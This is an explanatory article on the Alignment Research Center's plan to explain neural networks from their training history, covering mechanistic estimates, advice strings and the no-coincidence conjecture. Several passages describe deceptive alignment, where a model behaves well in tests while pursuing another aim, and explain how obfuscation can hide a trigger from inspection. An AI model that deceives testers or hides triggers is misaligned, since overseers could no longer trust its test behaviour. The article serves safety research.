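# Training history as an explanation of what neural networks do

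## Trained networks, explanations and obfuscation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a large set of examples. The result is usually a program that works, though no one can say how. People trying to find out have mostly examined the finished weights. Another source of evidence is the history of the weights, which includes their starting values, the training data, and how each weight changed during training. Some researchers hold that this history is enough to explain any surprising behaviour of a trained network, and that extracting the explanation takes about as much computation as the training did.

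The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, after leading alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes its reputation as unusually theoretical. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano. He returned as executive director in August 2026, after some years in which he also worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has since put him on its board. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) bases the programme on two conjectures. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds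 that people can feasibly find such explanations for neural networks.

### What a training run leaves behind

Training begins with random weights. The network processes a small batch of examples, and a formula, the loss, scores how far its outputs were from the right ones. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. Calculus then yields the gradient, a list with one entry per weight showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and the procedure moves every weight a small step the other way. In symbols,

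θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L_t(θ(t)),

where θ(t) is the list of weights after t steps, L_t is the loss on batch t, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Then comes the next batch. This is gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) where chance decides which examples go into each batch.

The *training transcript* is the full record of a run: the initial weights, the random seed, the data in order, and every update. The seed is a string from which a computer generates all the choices that look like chance. Much of the record is therefore redundant, because someone with the code, the data and the seed can in principle repeat the run and recover every intermediate network. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), formalizes training as an algorithm T that turns a seed s into weights θ = T(s), where s supplies the randomness for both the starting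 point and the choice of data at each step. Keeping a copy of a large network after every update would take an enormous amount of storage. ARC's proposal avoids this by running a second algorithm alongside training, which would process each update as it happens and gradually build up an explanation of the network.

The transcript explains little by itself. It might record that a weight rose by 0.0003 at step 90,000 because the rise lowered the loss on a batch of cooking recipes. Even with billions of such entries, which give the cause of every weight's value, the only way to find out what the network does with a new input is to run it. Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* plots how individual weights moved during training, and the plots are complicated even for its deliberately minimal examples.

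### Surprising regularities

Only surprising regularities in a network call for an explanation. These are patterns in its behaviour that would seem very unlikely to someone making a quick estimate without knowing the network's inner structure. ARC's main example is a trained language model's low loss. A model with random weights assigns roughly equal probability to tens of thousands of possible next words, so its loss is high. A trained model with the same architecture has a far lower loss. Very few possible settings of the weights achieve this, so something about these particular weights should explain it. Training selected them for low loss, but that leaves open how they achieve it.

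Surprises of this sort are common outside machine learning. Christiano's examples include simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table when one expected an even spread, and a search algorithm that succeeds 99% of the time when one expected 1%. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the dynamics well enough that a calculation agrees with the experiment. Neural networks are the exception. For example, it is easy to measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can calculate that rate from its weights.

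### Explanations for an algorithm to read

Such a calculation would need to use the structure of the network, and ARC calls a formal description of that structure an "explanation". The explanation, written π and also called an advice string, is a string of symbols that an algorithm takes as input, together with the weights, to predict some behaviour. It doesn't have to be understandable to people. In *Competing with sampling*, it may be as long as the list of weights, up to a constant factor, and just as unreadable.

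This departs from most work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, which looks for explanations that a human can follow. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* uses the example of GPT-3, an older language model with 175 billion weights, in whose output the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together. An explanation of that correlation might consist of 175 billion numbers. A person couldn't follow an explanation that long, but a computer could conceivably search for it while another computation searches for the weights. ARC considers this search less ambitious than interpretability in one respect, because an explanation that humans can understand is probably harder to find than an explanation of any kind.

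The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests explanations by prediction, because a feeling of insight can't show whether an explanation is good if nobody reads it. For a network trained to have low loss, ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) treats an explanation as an estimate of the loss deduced from the network's structure. Such estimates can be very poor. If a model has to choose among ten numbers, a guess of 10% accuracy, made without looking at the weights, is already an estimate of the right type. A string offered as an explanation could also simply contain the correct answer. ARC prevents this by requiring the same string to serve for many questions about the network, chosen at random after the string is fixed.

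A circuit with three inputs shows the whole idea in miniature. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the circuit computes

(x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3).

One can estimate how often the output is 1 by working forward gate by gate, tracking only the probability of a 1 at each point and treating the two inputs to every gate as independent. Then x1 AND x2 is 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, as is x2 AND x3, so the estimate for the final gate is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because the output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1, which happens in one case out of eight.

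The error arises because x2 feeds both inner gates. If x1 AND x2 is 1, then x2 is 1, so x2 AND x3 depends only on x3. Its probability of being 1 is then 1/2, where the calculation used 1/4, and the correct probability for the whole circuit is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Since the shared x2 explains the discrepancy, an advice string for this circuit only needs to contain a pointer to it. With that pointer, an algorithm can drop the independence assumption at the one place it fails and get 1/8 without running the circuit.

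A proof about a large network would have to bound every possible interaction between its parts, including the many that make no difference. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead starts by assuming that there is no structure, and revises the estimate when someone points some out. The estimate can therefore be wrong, as 1/16 was, for as long as a relevant piece of structure goes unnoticed.

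### Mechanistic estimates and sampling

If a network has only eight possible inputs, we can try them all and need no other method. But a network that takes n bits has 2^n possible inputs, and for n = 100 that is about 10^30, too many to try. The usual solution is sampling, which means running the network on some random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is hard to beat because random inputs are very likely to be representative, however the network works internally.

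A *mechanistic estimate*, by contrast, is deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. (ARC's older term is "heuristic" argument or explanation.) In an extreme example from ARC, a quick structural argument puts a network's average output at 0 and gives no other information about it, but the network then returns 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. The sampling estimate is 1. The mechanistic estimate changes the value only for those hundred inputs and keeps 0 for all the others, which gives an average of 100/2^n, or around 8 × 10^-29 for n = 100.

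This would be a perverse bet about that network, since a run of a hundred 1s surely has a reason. But sampling only supports the inference that a reason exists, without revealing what it is. The mechanistic estimate can rise to 1 only when the advice string supplies the reason, and ARC believes that if the network always returns 1, there is a short explanation for it. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, with suitable advice, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

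ARC accepts the handicap because sampling can miss dangerous behaviour. One worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other aim, so that good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave when it matters. Another is that some disasters are too rare to find by sampling. If a disaster requires three conditions together, each of which holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the system shows that they are independent, its probability is 10^-18. Measuring that directly would take about 10^18 samples, whereas measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

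The weakness of this approach is that "mechanistic" has no formal definition, as Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. His working rule bans extrapolation about the parts of a network as well as the whole. For example, if two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred samples, researchers may not assume that they do so in general. Researchers may choose inputs at random, as long as they draw no conclusions about inputs they haven't examined.

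For some networks, the method already works without advice. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) studies wide networks with a simple layered design and random weights. The researchers started from the known distribution of the inputs and calculated an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. Without running the network, they estimated its average output more accurately than sampling would with the same amount of computation. Their calculation treats the distribution of values inside the network as roughly bell-shaped and tracks the largest departures from that shape. Training disrupts this approach because it can make more specific and intricate departures important. ARC suspects that the remedy is an advice string that identifies which departures to track and changes slightly with each gradient step. It compares the plan to a proof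 by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and a single training step is the inductive step. ARC doesn't yet have the inductive step and expects it to be much harder than the base case.

### Why reading the finished program may fail

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that the advice can always be worked out from the finished weights alone, though that would be simpler than using the history. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its code reveals nothing useful beyond its input-output behaviour. The strong form that matters here is *indistinguishability obfuscation*. A method meets this definition if, whenever two programs of the same size return the same output on every input, no efficient procedure can tell which obfuscated program came from which original. Winer describes it more loosely, saying that an observer with realistic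 computing power learns nothing from the code except what the program does. Cryptographers showed in 2001 that no method can achieve quite that much for every program, but most of them, as Winer writes, believe that indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

The definition concerns only programs that behave identically, but a standard construction uses it to hide a trigger that changes a program's output. Program A always returns 0. Program B contains a stored 256-bit string y. It stretches its 128-bit input into 256 bits by a cryptographic formula, and returns 1 if the result equals y and 0 otherwise. If y is truly random, almost certainly no input produces it, so B behaves exactly like A and the two are indistinguishable after scrambling. Now suppose the programmer picks a secret input and stores the string it produces as y, which makes that input a trigger. If the formula is good, no efficient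 test can tell this y from a random one, so the scrambled B with a trigger looks just like the scrambled B without one, and therefore just like the scrambled A. Reading the scrambled code does not reveal the trigger, and sampling would have to hit one input among 2^128.

The programmer, though, knows the trigger. The original code and the random choices made in scrambling it are a short explanation of the scrambled program, and anyone who has them can repeat the scrambling and compare the results. A reader who has only the scrambled program has no feasible way to recover them.

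ARC's plan depends on that difference. Winer grants that if someone obfuscated a model's weights in this way, analyzing the weights alone would be hopeless in the worst case. He proposes watching the training and noting each new structure as it enters the weights. A developer who does this has, like the programmer, been there from the start. But the programmer started with a legible program, which is preserved in the record of the scrambling, while an ordinary training run contains no legible version at any stage, only random numbers and then a very long series of small changes to them. On the other hand, nobody in an ordinary run set out to hide anything. Is the resulting network in the same position as a deliberately scrambled program, given that its developer could observe every step of its making?

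## The claim that explaining costs no more than training

ARC thinks that the developer is much better placed than the reader of a scrambled program, because someone who watches a structure form can describe it with about as much compute as it took to form. This view rests on three claims. The *existence claim* is that every surprising regularity in a network has a short explanation. The *findability claim* is that an algorithm can find that explanation with about as much compute as it took to train the network. The *history claim* is that the training transcript contains what the algorithm needs, even where the finished weights do not.

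None of these claims implies the next. Suppose someone picks a 600-digit number at random. Its prime factors fit on one page, but for a typical number of that size nobody knows a practical way to find them all, and a full record of how the person picked the number doesn't help. So a short answer can exist and still be impractical to find, even for someone who knows how the question was produced. This isn't a counterexample to ARC's view, since nobody is surprised that a random number has factors.

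Findability could also be true without the history claim. If some fast procedure always extracted the explanation from the finished weights, developers could delete the transcript and still find the explanation. Conversely, the transcript might contain the explanation in a form nobody can use. It includes the finished weights, so it holds at least as much information as they do, but extracting an explanation from it might take a million times as long as training did. ARC therefore needs a separate argument for findability.

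### Searching for a model and its explanation together

Christiano gave such an argument in December 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* He regarded the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan. His argument assumes that we have a formal definition of an explanation, and a program, called the verifier, that scores any string proposed as one. Finding an explanation is then a search problem, and we can compare the computation it requires with the computation used in the search that found the weights.

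Suppose an explanation is never longer than the model it explains, and the developer finds the model by trying every possible setting of its weights. A tiny model that takes 20 bits to write down has 2^20 settings, about a million. If its explanation also fits in 20 bits, trying every explanation takes about a million trials too, whereas a 30-bit explanation could take a billion. Even with equal numbers of trials, the two searches take about the same time only if the verifier can score an explanation about as fast as the developer can score a model.

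Christiano extends the argument to random search, which stops at the first good model. If one in a thousand settings of the weights is good, the search takes about a thousand trials, however many weights there are. A random search for the explanation is as fast only if about one string in a thousand is a good explanation. The relevant limit is therefore how much selection went into the model, which may be much less than the model's length suggests.

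Local search is a more realistic way to train a large network than trying every setting. It makes small random changes to the current model until one lowers the loss, keeps that change, and repeats. Here Christiano needs the size limit to hold at every step. The edit that turns a good explanation of the model at step N into a good explanation at step N + 1 must be no larger than the change to the model. Searching for the edit then takes no longer than searching for the change, and the two searches can run side by side throughout training.

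This condition is demanding because a small change to a model can have large effects. For example, a network might gradually build a mechanism for one rare kind of input, and a single small change might then apply that mechanism to every input. An explanation that had ignored the rare case would suddenly need a long addition, while one that had recorded the mechanism as it formed would need only a short edit. So the condition is believable only for an explanation that tracks nearly everything the network learns, including things that hardly matter yet.

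Real training uses gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights at once instead of trying random changes that could be counted. Christiano offers no separate argument for gradient descent. He writes that it is more complicated to analyze, but that he finds it very plausible that the argument works there too if it works for local search. To learn an explanation by gradient descent, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would need a score whose gradient shows how to adjust each part of the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* limits the explanation to roughly the length of the weights, partly because computing the explanation's gradient should take no longer than computing the gradient of the weights. ARC's other, more philosophical reason is that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more non-redundant structure than its own size could hold.

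### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano used an example from the Game of Life to argue that explanations are not always shorter than models. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These few rules correspond to the model, and simulating the grid corresponds to running it.

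Most patterns that form on a randomly filled grid die out or settle into static debris, but some small ones travel. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that moves diagonally. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers two sensors on a diagonal, A and B, placed so that a glider passing through A reaches B 100 steps later. A quick estimate that ignores gliders makes it extremely rare for A to signal and then B to signal 100 steps later. A rough argument that includes gliders, which explain the difference, puts it at about one in 25,000 time steps.

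A glider is easy to describe, but other correlations might depend on much larger patterns. Christiano puts the rules of the game at perhaps 200 bits and imagines a correlation that makes sense only in terms of one particular pattern of 250 cells. Writing down that pattern takes 250 bits, one per cell. Trying all 250-bit strings takes 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times as long as trying all 200-bit strings. Such patterns can be arbitrarily large, so an explanation can be longer than the model by any amount.

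Christiano repairs the argument by counting the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it. Gliders produce a noticeable correlation only because the simulation is big enough for them to emerge often. Suppose, for illustration, that one random patch of grid in a million produces a glider. A simulation that covers a billion patches will contain about a thousand gliders, while a search through random patches should find its first after about a million. The search therefore takes about a thousandth as much computation as the simulation. Christiano concludes that finding the glider takes less computation than running the model once, even if gradient descent on a string the size of the rules would never reach it.

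For neural networks, this broader limit is still close to the compute used in training, because training runs the network on every example. But the repair depends on the pattern being common. ARC also wants to estimate the probability of disasters that might never occur during training, and a search that finds only common patterns would miss them. The approach can still work if a rare disaster is a combination of common parts, like the three independent conditions that each hold on one input in a million. It is harder if the disaster has a single, indivisible cause that never appears in training.

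Christiano called the limit on the compute needed to find explanations the key conjecture. He said only that it looked plausible and that ARC had found no clear counterexample.

### The matching sampling principle in symbols

In 2025 ARC stated its conjectures more precisely in *Competing with sampling*. The paper starts with an architecture M, a network design whose weights are not yet set. Filling in the weights θ gives a particular network, M_θ, which turns an input x into a number. The task is to estimate μ(θ), the network's average output over random inputs. An estimator G does this from the weights θ, an advice string π, and a tolerance ε that sets how accurate the estimate should be.

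ARC's first attempt at the principle is that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for any weights θ, there is an advice string π of length at most O(|θ|) with which G meets two limits for every ε above zero:

time taken by G ≤ O(Time(M_θ) / ε²)

(G(θ, π, ε) − μ(θ))² ≤ ε² · V(θ)

Here O(...) means "some fixed multiple of", Time(M_θ) is the time the network takes to run once, and V(θ) is the variance of its output over random inputs. The estimator must also be mechanistic, which is still an informal condition.

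Both limits come from sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes 1/ε² times as long as one run, and the expected squared error is the variance divided by the number of runs, or ε² · V(θ). If ε is 0.01, the time limit allows about 10,000 runs. For a network that returns 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4 and the permitted squared error is 0.000025, so the estimate may be off by half a percentage point.

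As it stands, the advice could simply state μ(θ). The random questions that prevent this enter the formula as a second input to the network, the context c. In chess, for example, c could be a position and x the random choices that two programs make as they play on from it, with an output of 1 if White wins. Now μ(θ, c) is White's chance of winning from position c. Someone fixes the advice before anyone draws c at random. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 possible questions, and even a trillion-entry string can't hold all the answers. The corrected requirement is

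avg_c [ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(θ, c))² ] ≤ ε² · avg_c [ V(θ, c) ],

where avg_c is the average over random contexts and V(θ, c) is the variance over x with c held fixed.

The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts c, because some contexts may be impossibly hard. For example, c could be a program that the network runs on x. An estimator that had to be accurate for every context would have to analyze even the hardest such programs, and the advice couldn't help with a particular program because it can't depend on c.

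An example from *Competing with sampling* shows why ARC expects a mechanistic estimator to match sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the gap. Suppose that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit returns 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. The advice then contains only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator uses its time to try combinations. If it has time for 512, it can count the rest as evenly split between 0 and 1, and its error will be somewhat smaller than that of sampling.

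In this example, the advice describes the structure, and computation handles the unstructured detail. When most of the work is computing such detail, a mechanistic estimate can be only slightly better than sampling. This is why ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates match sampling in general, though it expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### Sharing the seed with the explainer

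So far the principle is a version of the existence claim. Good advice exists for all weights, but possibly nobody can find it, and ARC concedes that this makes the statement look rather useless. A second version, called "train and explain", adds a limit on cost. It pairs the training algorithm T, which turns a seed s into weights T(s), with an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into advice E(s). For every T there must be an E with

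Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)),

such that the estimator keeps to its earlier time limit and satisfies

avg_{c,s} [ (G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − μ(T(s), c))² ] ≤ ε² · avg_{c,s} [ V(T(s), c) ].

E is the second algorithm that ARC would run alongside training. The shared seed lets E rerun T in the time the original run took, with access to every update in the training history.

E could instead ignore the training history and study only the final weights. If that always worked, the train-and-explain principle would be true and the transcript would be unnecessary. The argument that E needs the transcript rests on cryptographic results about obfuscation.

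The new inequality averages over seeds as well as contexts, so it describes how well the method works across many possible training runs. The estimate could still be badly wrong on an unlucky seed. The existence version is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited computing power, so T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful advice. ARC thinks that for any limits on T's time or memory, some E can do its job within the same limits. This conjecture is much bolder than the existence version, because an unlimited E can try every string, and its success would be little evidence of what an E with realistic computing limits could do.

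If E takes exactly as long as T, the explanation doubles the cost of training, so a $100 million run would cost $200 million. ARC calls the extra cost of making a system safe an alignment tax, and considers a tax of 100% a small price for avoiding catastrophe. But the inequality allows E to take any fixed multiple of T's time. An explainer that took 50 times as long as training would satisfy it, but would add $5 billion to the cost of the same run, which few developers would pay.

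The inequality does rule out explanations whose compute grows faster than the compute used for training, for example with its square. Christiano applies the same test to ARC's methods, writing in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to abandon a method that doesn't scale as well as training.

*Competing with sampling* expresses less confidence in using compression to find the explanation. It calls weights efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild them in time proportional to their length. On this approach, any structure that misleads a mechanistic estimate should also allow a shorter description of the weights. ARC would first look for an estimator that needs no advice for networks that can't be compressed. For other networks, the estimator would receive the compressed version as advice and work on that. But T might have just enough time to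 find weights with a special structure, and *Competing with sampling* leaves open whether E would then have enough time to find the matching compression. It calls the direction promising enough to explore.

### ARC's plan in 2026

By 2026 these ideas had become a plan for making AI systems safer, which Winer sets out in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Software would monitor training, detect structure as it enters the weights, and turn that structure into advice. An estimator would use the advice and a description of the inputs the model will face to calculate something like the probability of a catastrophic failure. The developer would then train the model to lower that probability.

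Winer thinks the key advantage over testing is that developers need not wait for a catastrophe to turn up in a sample. Monitoring training should also keep the estimator up to date with what the model knows. Suppose a model learns that certain chemicals would make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer, and no human knows this. If the advice incorporates each fact as the model learns it, the estimate of harm will include the damage. Winer thinks it would be completely infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished model, but probably possible to extract them during training.

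How to turn structure into advice is still mostly guesswork. Winer's best guess is also some form of compression. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned by playing against itself and had no training set. A short program with the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines every weight in AlphaZero. But getting anything out of that program would require repeating the entire training run. Winer suggests that good advice might contain a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run. He admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

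The search for an explanation may also extend to things the network never learned. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises this risk in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might then use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity. Matolcsi points out that such a search could take arbitrarily more compute than training did, and could use up its budget before it reached anything related to deception. When he left, ARC had no method for directing the search to the right questions.

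Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer thinks it needs one. It now imagines a family of estimators G_m, where m is the amount of computation available, and a single explanation that builds up during training. For a network with a trillion weights, this explanation would have roughly a trillion entries and would help with typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. Nobody has to decide which unstructured details deserve an explanation, because the estimator works through more of them as m increases.

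The existence claim has also become more ambitious. Christiano says that in 2025 ARC expected to accept some logical facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, as regularities with no further explanation. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, with exceptions only for facts about data from an unknown source. ARC no longer has to decide which parts of a network's reasoning to leave unexplained, but the explainer, E, has more to explain. E must capture all the structure that the network learned, as fast as the network learned it, without picking up structure that the network didn't learn. ARC has yet to find an algorithm that does this for trained networks in general.

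### Christiano's two bets

Christiano bases ARC's programme on two bets. The first is that explanations exist, which is close to what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. The second, much riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

Christiano's evidence for the findability bet comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds phenomena far more complex than anything they studied. Christiano hopes that the kind of effort that is enough to discover something is also enough to explain it, so that gradient descent could find the explanations too if researchers knew how to set up the search.

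Christiano applies the same idea to programs that people write. Suppose ARC wanted to predict the results of games between a neural network and a hand-coded chess program. Gradient descent would learn the explanation of the network, but someone would have to write the explanation of the hand-coded program. He conjectures that writing it would not be much harder than designing the program was.

The historical record in mathematics is encouraging evidence that explanations exist, but weaker evidence about how much effort they take. Mathematicians count a phenomenon as explained whether the work took a week or a century, while the claim is about the ratio between the effort of explaining a phenomenon and the effort of finding it. Christiano calls it a hypothesis about scaling laws, meaning that this ratio must stay manageable as the phenomena become more complex. Mathematicians also choose what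 to work on and may prefer problems they expect to solve, whereas gradient descent selects for whatever lowers the loss, whether or not it has an accessible explanation.

One commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that this sounded like a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. Most computer scientists believe it is false. Christiano replied that his bet might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. One important difference is that ARC's explainer can observe how the thing it must explain came about. For example, if a computer multiplies two large random primes, recovering them from the product is extremely hard as far as anyone knows, but an observer who saw the computer choose them already knows what they are. This example is unusually favourable, though, because an observer of ordinary training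 never gets to see the whole answer at once.

### Explanations that people could understand

Interpretability research that aims at human understanding rests on a different optimistic assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the knowledge involved falls within some level of complexity, which they leave for others to define. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most".

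The main threat to this principle is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a network uses in its computations but humans could never understand, even with unlimited effort or translation. If networks depend heavily on these concepts, attempts to explain networks to people will fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider at least the weak form of optimism essential to the field, but they do not argue that it is true. They call on others to formalize it and then try to prove it.

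Alien concepts would be no obstacle to ARC, since its explanations are for an algorithm to read. Explanatory Optimism, on the other hand, sets no limit on the resources used to explain a network. The strong form allows people as much time as they need, as well as memory aids and other tools. If a team of researchers took a century to understand one network, that would be consistent with the strong form, but the explanation would come too late for a developer who needs it by the time training ends.

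## Whether every surprising regularity has a reason

A search for an explanation can succeed only if one exists, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes one always does. This belief comes from mathematics. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers asked in a philosophical paper why mathematicians feel sure of statements that nobody has proved. Eric Neyman takes up Gowers's answer in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), which begins with the digits of π.

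Mathematicians believe that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of π's decimal expansion, though they have no proof. The first million decimal places contain 100,229 threes, and random digits would typically give within a few hundred of 100,000. If there were 110,000 threes, about 33 standard deviations too many, no mathematician would attribute the excess to chance. Gowers's *no-coincidence principle* is that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Mathematicians see no reason for any digit of π to be more common than the others, least of all a reason whose effect wouldn't show in the first million places, so they conclude that all the digits are equally common.

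Gowers's principle is different from induction. Someone reasoning by induction from 110,000 threes would expect about as many in the next million places. The principle implies only that the surplus has a reason, and that reason might imply that the surplus continues or that it stops. If the surplus continued forever for no reason, induction would have given the right answer and the principle would be false. Mechanistic estimates differ from sampling in the same way.

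### Chebyshev's bias

A reason in this sense doesn't have to be a proof. Neyman's example is Chebyshev's bias, a pattern in the prime numbers. Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Among the primes up to a given number, those with remainder 3 nearly always outnumber those with remainder 1, although the two kinds are equally common in the long run and a simple estimate would have the lead pass back and forth. The primes with remainder 3 lead by 13 to 11 below 100 and first fall behind at 26,861.

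The square of any odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The formulas that describe how primes are distributed count the square of a prime as half a prime, and this combined count splits evenly between remainders 1 and 3. Since the squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, slightly fewer primes must do so. Up to 100 there are three squares of odd primes (9, 25 and 49), which predicts a shortfall of one and a half primes, and the actual shortfall is two.

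Proving this is much harder. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak derived the bias from two assumptions about Dirichlet L-functions, which encode how primes divide among remainders. One was the generalized Riemann hypothesis, that the important zeros of these functions lie on a single line. The other was that the heights of the zeros along that line are independent, meaning that no combination of them with whole-number coefficients adds up to zero. If both hold, remainder 3 leads about 99.6% of the time, measured on a logarithmic scale.

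Both assumptions were unproven when Neyman wrote. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the first with the company's AI, Claude. He and Claude also wrote the proof in a form that a computer can check step by step. The proof doesn't prove the second assumption, so Chebyshev's bias is still a conditional theorem. The argument about squares takes a paragraph, while the proof of the first assumption alone, as Alpöge first released it, is extremely long. ARC claims only that an equivalent of that paragraph always exists. The mathematician John Conway called statements with this kind of support "probvious".

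### A precise version for circuits

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC formulated a precise version for a narrow setting, reversible circuits. A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into a string of the same length, and different inputs always give different outputs.

Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there exists a verifier V, an algorithm that takes a circuit C and an advice string π and runs in polynomial time, such that

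- for every C that has property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

"Polynomial" here means at most some fixed power of the circuit's size. This limit is generous, since it could allow a billion symbols of advice for a circuit of a thousand gates. Neyman thinks the conjecture is probably true even if the advice can be only slightly longer than the circuit's description, a limit closer to what ARC needs for neural networks.

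To see why P would be a coincidence, take n = 10. The circuit then handles 30 bits, and 2^20 inputs, a little over a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of their outputs has a chance of 2^-10, or 1 in 1,024, of also ending in ten zeros. One expects about 1,024 such hits. The chance of none at all is

(1 − 2^-10)^(2^20) ≈ e^-1024,

which is about 10^-445.

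Even that isn't quite outrageous, because there are so many circuits. A random circuit, as Neyman defines it, has n² layers of n gates, and each gate applies one of 40,320 possible rules to three bits. For n = 10 that is 1,000 gates, and the choice of rules alone gives more than 10^4,600 circuits, so a great many of them should have P by luck. But for n = 20, the chance is only about 10^-455,000 and there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, so not even one should have P by luck. Exceptions at small n don't threaten the conjecture, which is about what happens as n grows.

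Yet there are circuits of every size with property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because of an obvious structure, since it turns an input that ends in zeros into an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some structure that V can recognize with the help of a short string. ARC's researchers randomly generated small circuits with P and could see the structure at a glance. This is mild support at best, since a small circuit has little room for structure that is hard to see.

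V may also accept some circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit for n = 10 leaves its first ten bits unchanged and scrambles the other twenty. Among inputs that end in ten zeros, only the middle ten bits affect whether there is a hit. That leaves 1,024 cases, with one expected hit and a chance of about 37% that there is none. Circuits of this type that have P may have nothing else in common, so V has to accept the fact that the first ten bits are unchanged as a sufficient reason. It will then also accept the other 63% of these circuits, which lack P. The advice only has to show why P wouldn't be surprising.

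### Versions that didn't work

ARC first tried simpler settings, including counting triangles in random graphs. If three groups contain 10,000 points each, and each pair of points from different groups is linked with a probability of 1 in 100, one expects about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. A graph with far more than ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC found that a version of the principle is true here. Given short advice, a very fast verifier can recognize all such graphs while accepting almost no random ones. But the researchers decided that these graphs were too simple for the result to mean much.

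They then considered circuits that take n bits and return a single bit, with the property that the output is always 1. This failed for two reasons. First, random circuits of this kind don't behave like random functions, and in some natural versions most of them return the same bit whatever the input, so a constant output isn't surprising. Second, the verifier didn't need advice, because it could run the circuit on twenty random inputs, and a circuit that behaved like a random function would return 1 on all of them only about once in a million times.

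The next version used circuits that take 2n bits and return n bits, with the property that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because a circuit without the property might return all zeros on only one input in 2^n. But random circuits of this type can still return the same output for every input. ARC settled on reversible circuits because they can't do this. Neyman acknowledges that someone may find a clever sampling method that makes the current version trivial too, in which case ARC would revise it.

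### Why the conjecture is hard to settle

The second condition applies to 99% of random circuits, and raising that figure to 100% would completely change the conjecture. A single hit is enough to show that a circuit lacks P, but showing that a circuit has P apparently requires ruling out all 2^(2n) candidates. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check, and coNP is the class where every "no" has one. Most computer scientists, including ARC's researchers, believe that the two classes differ.

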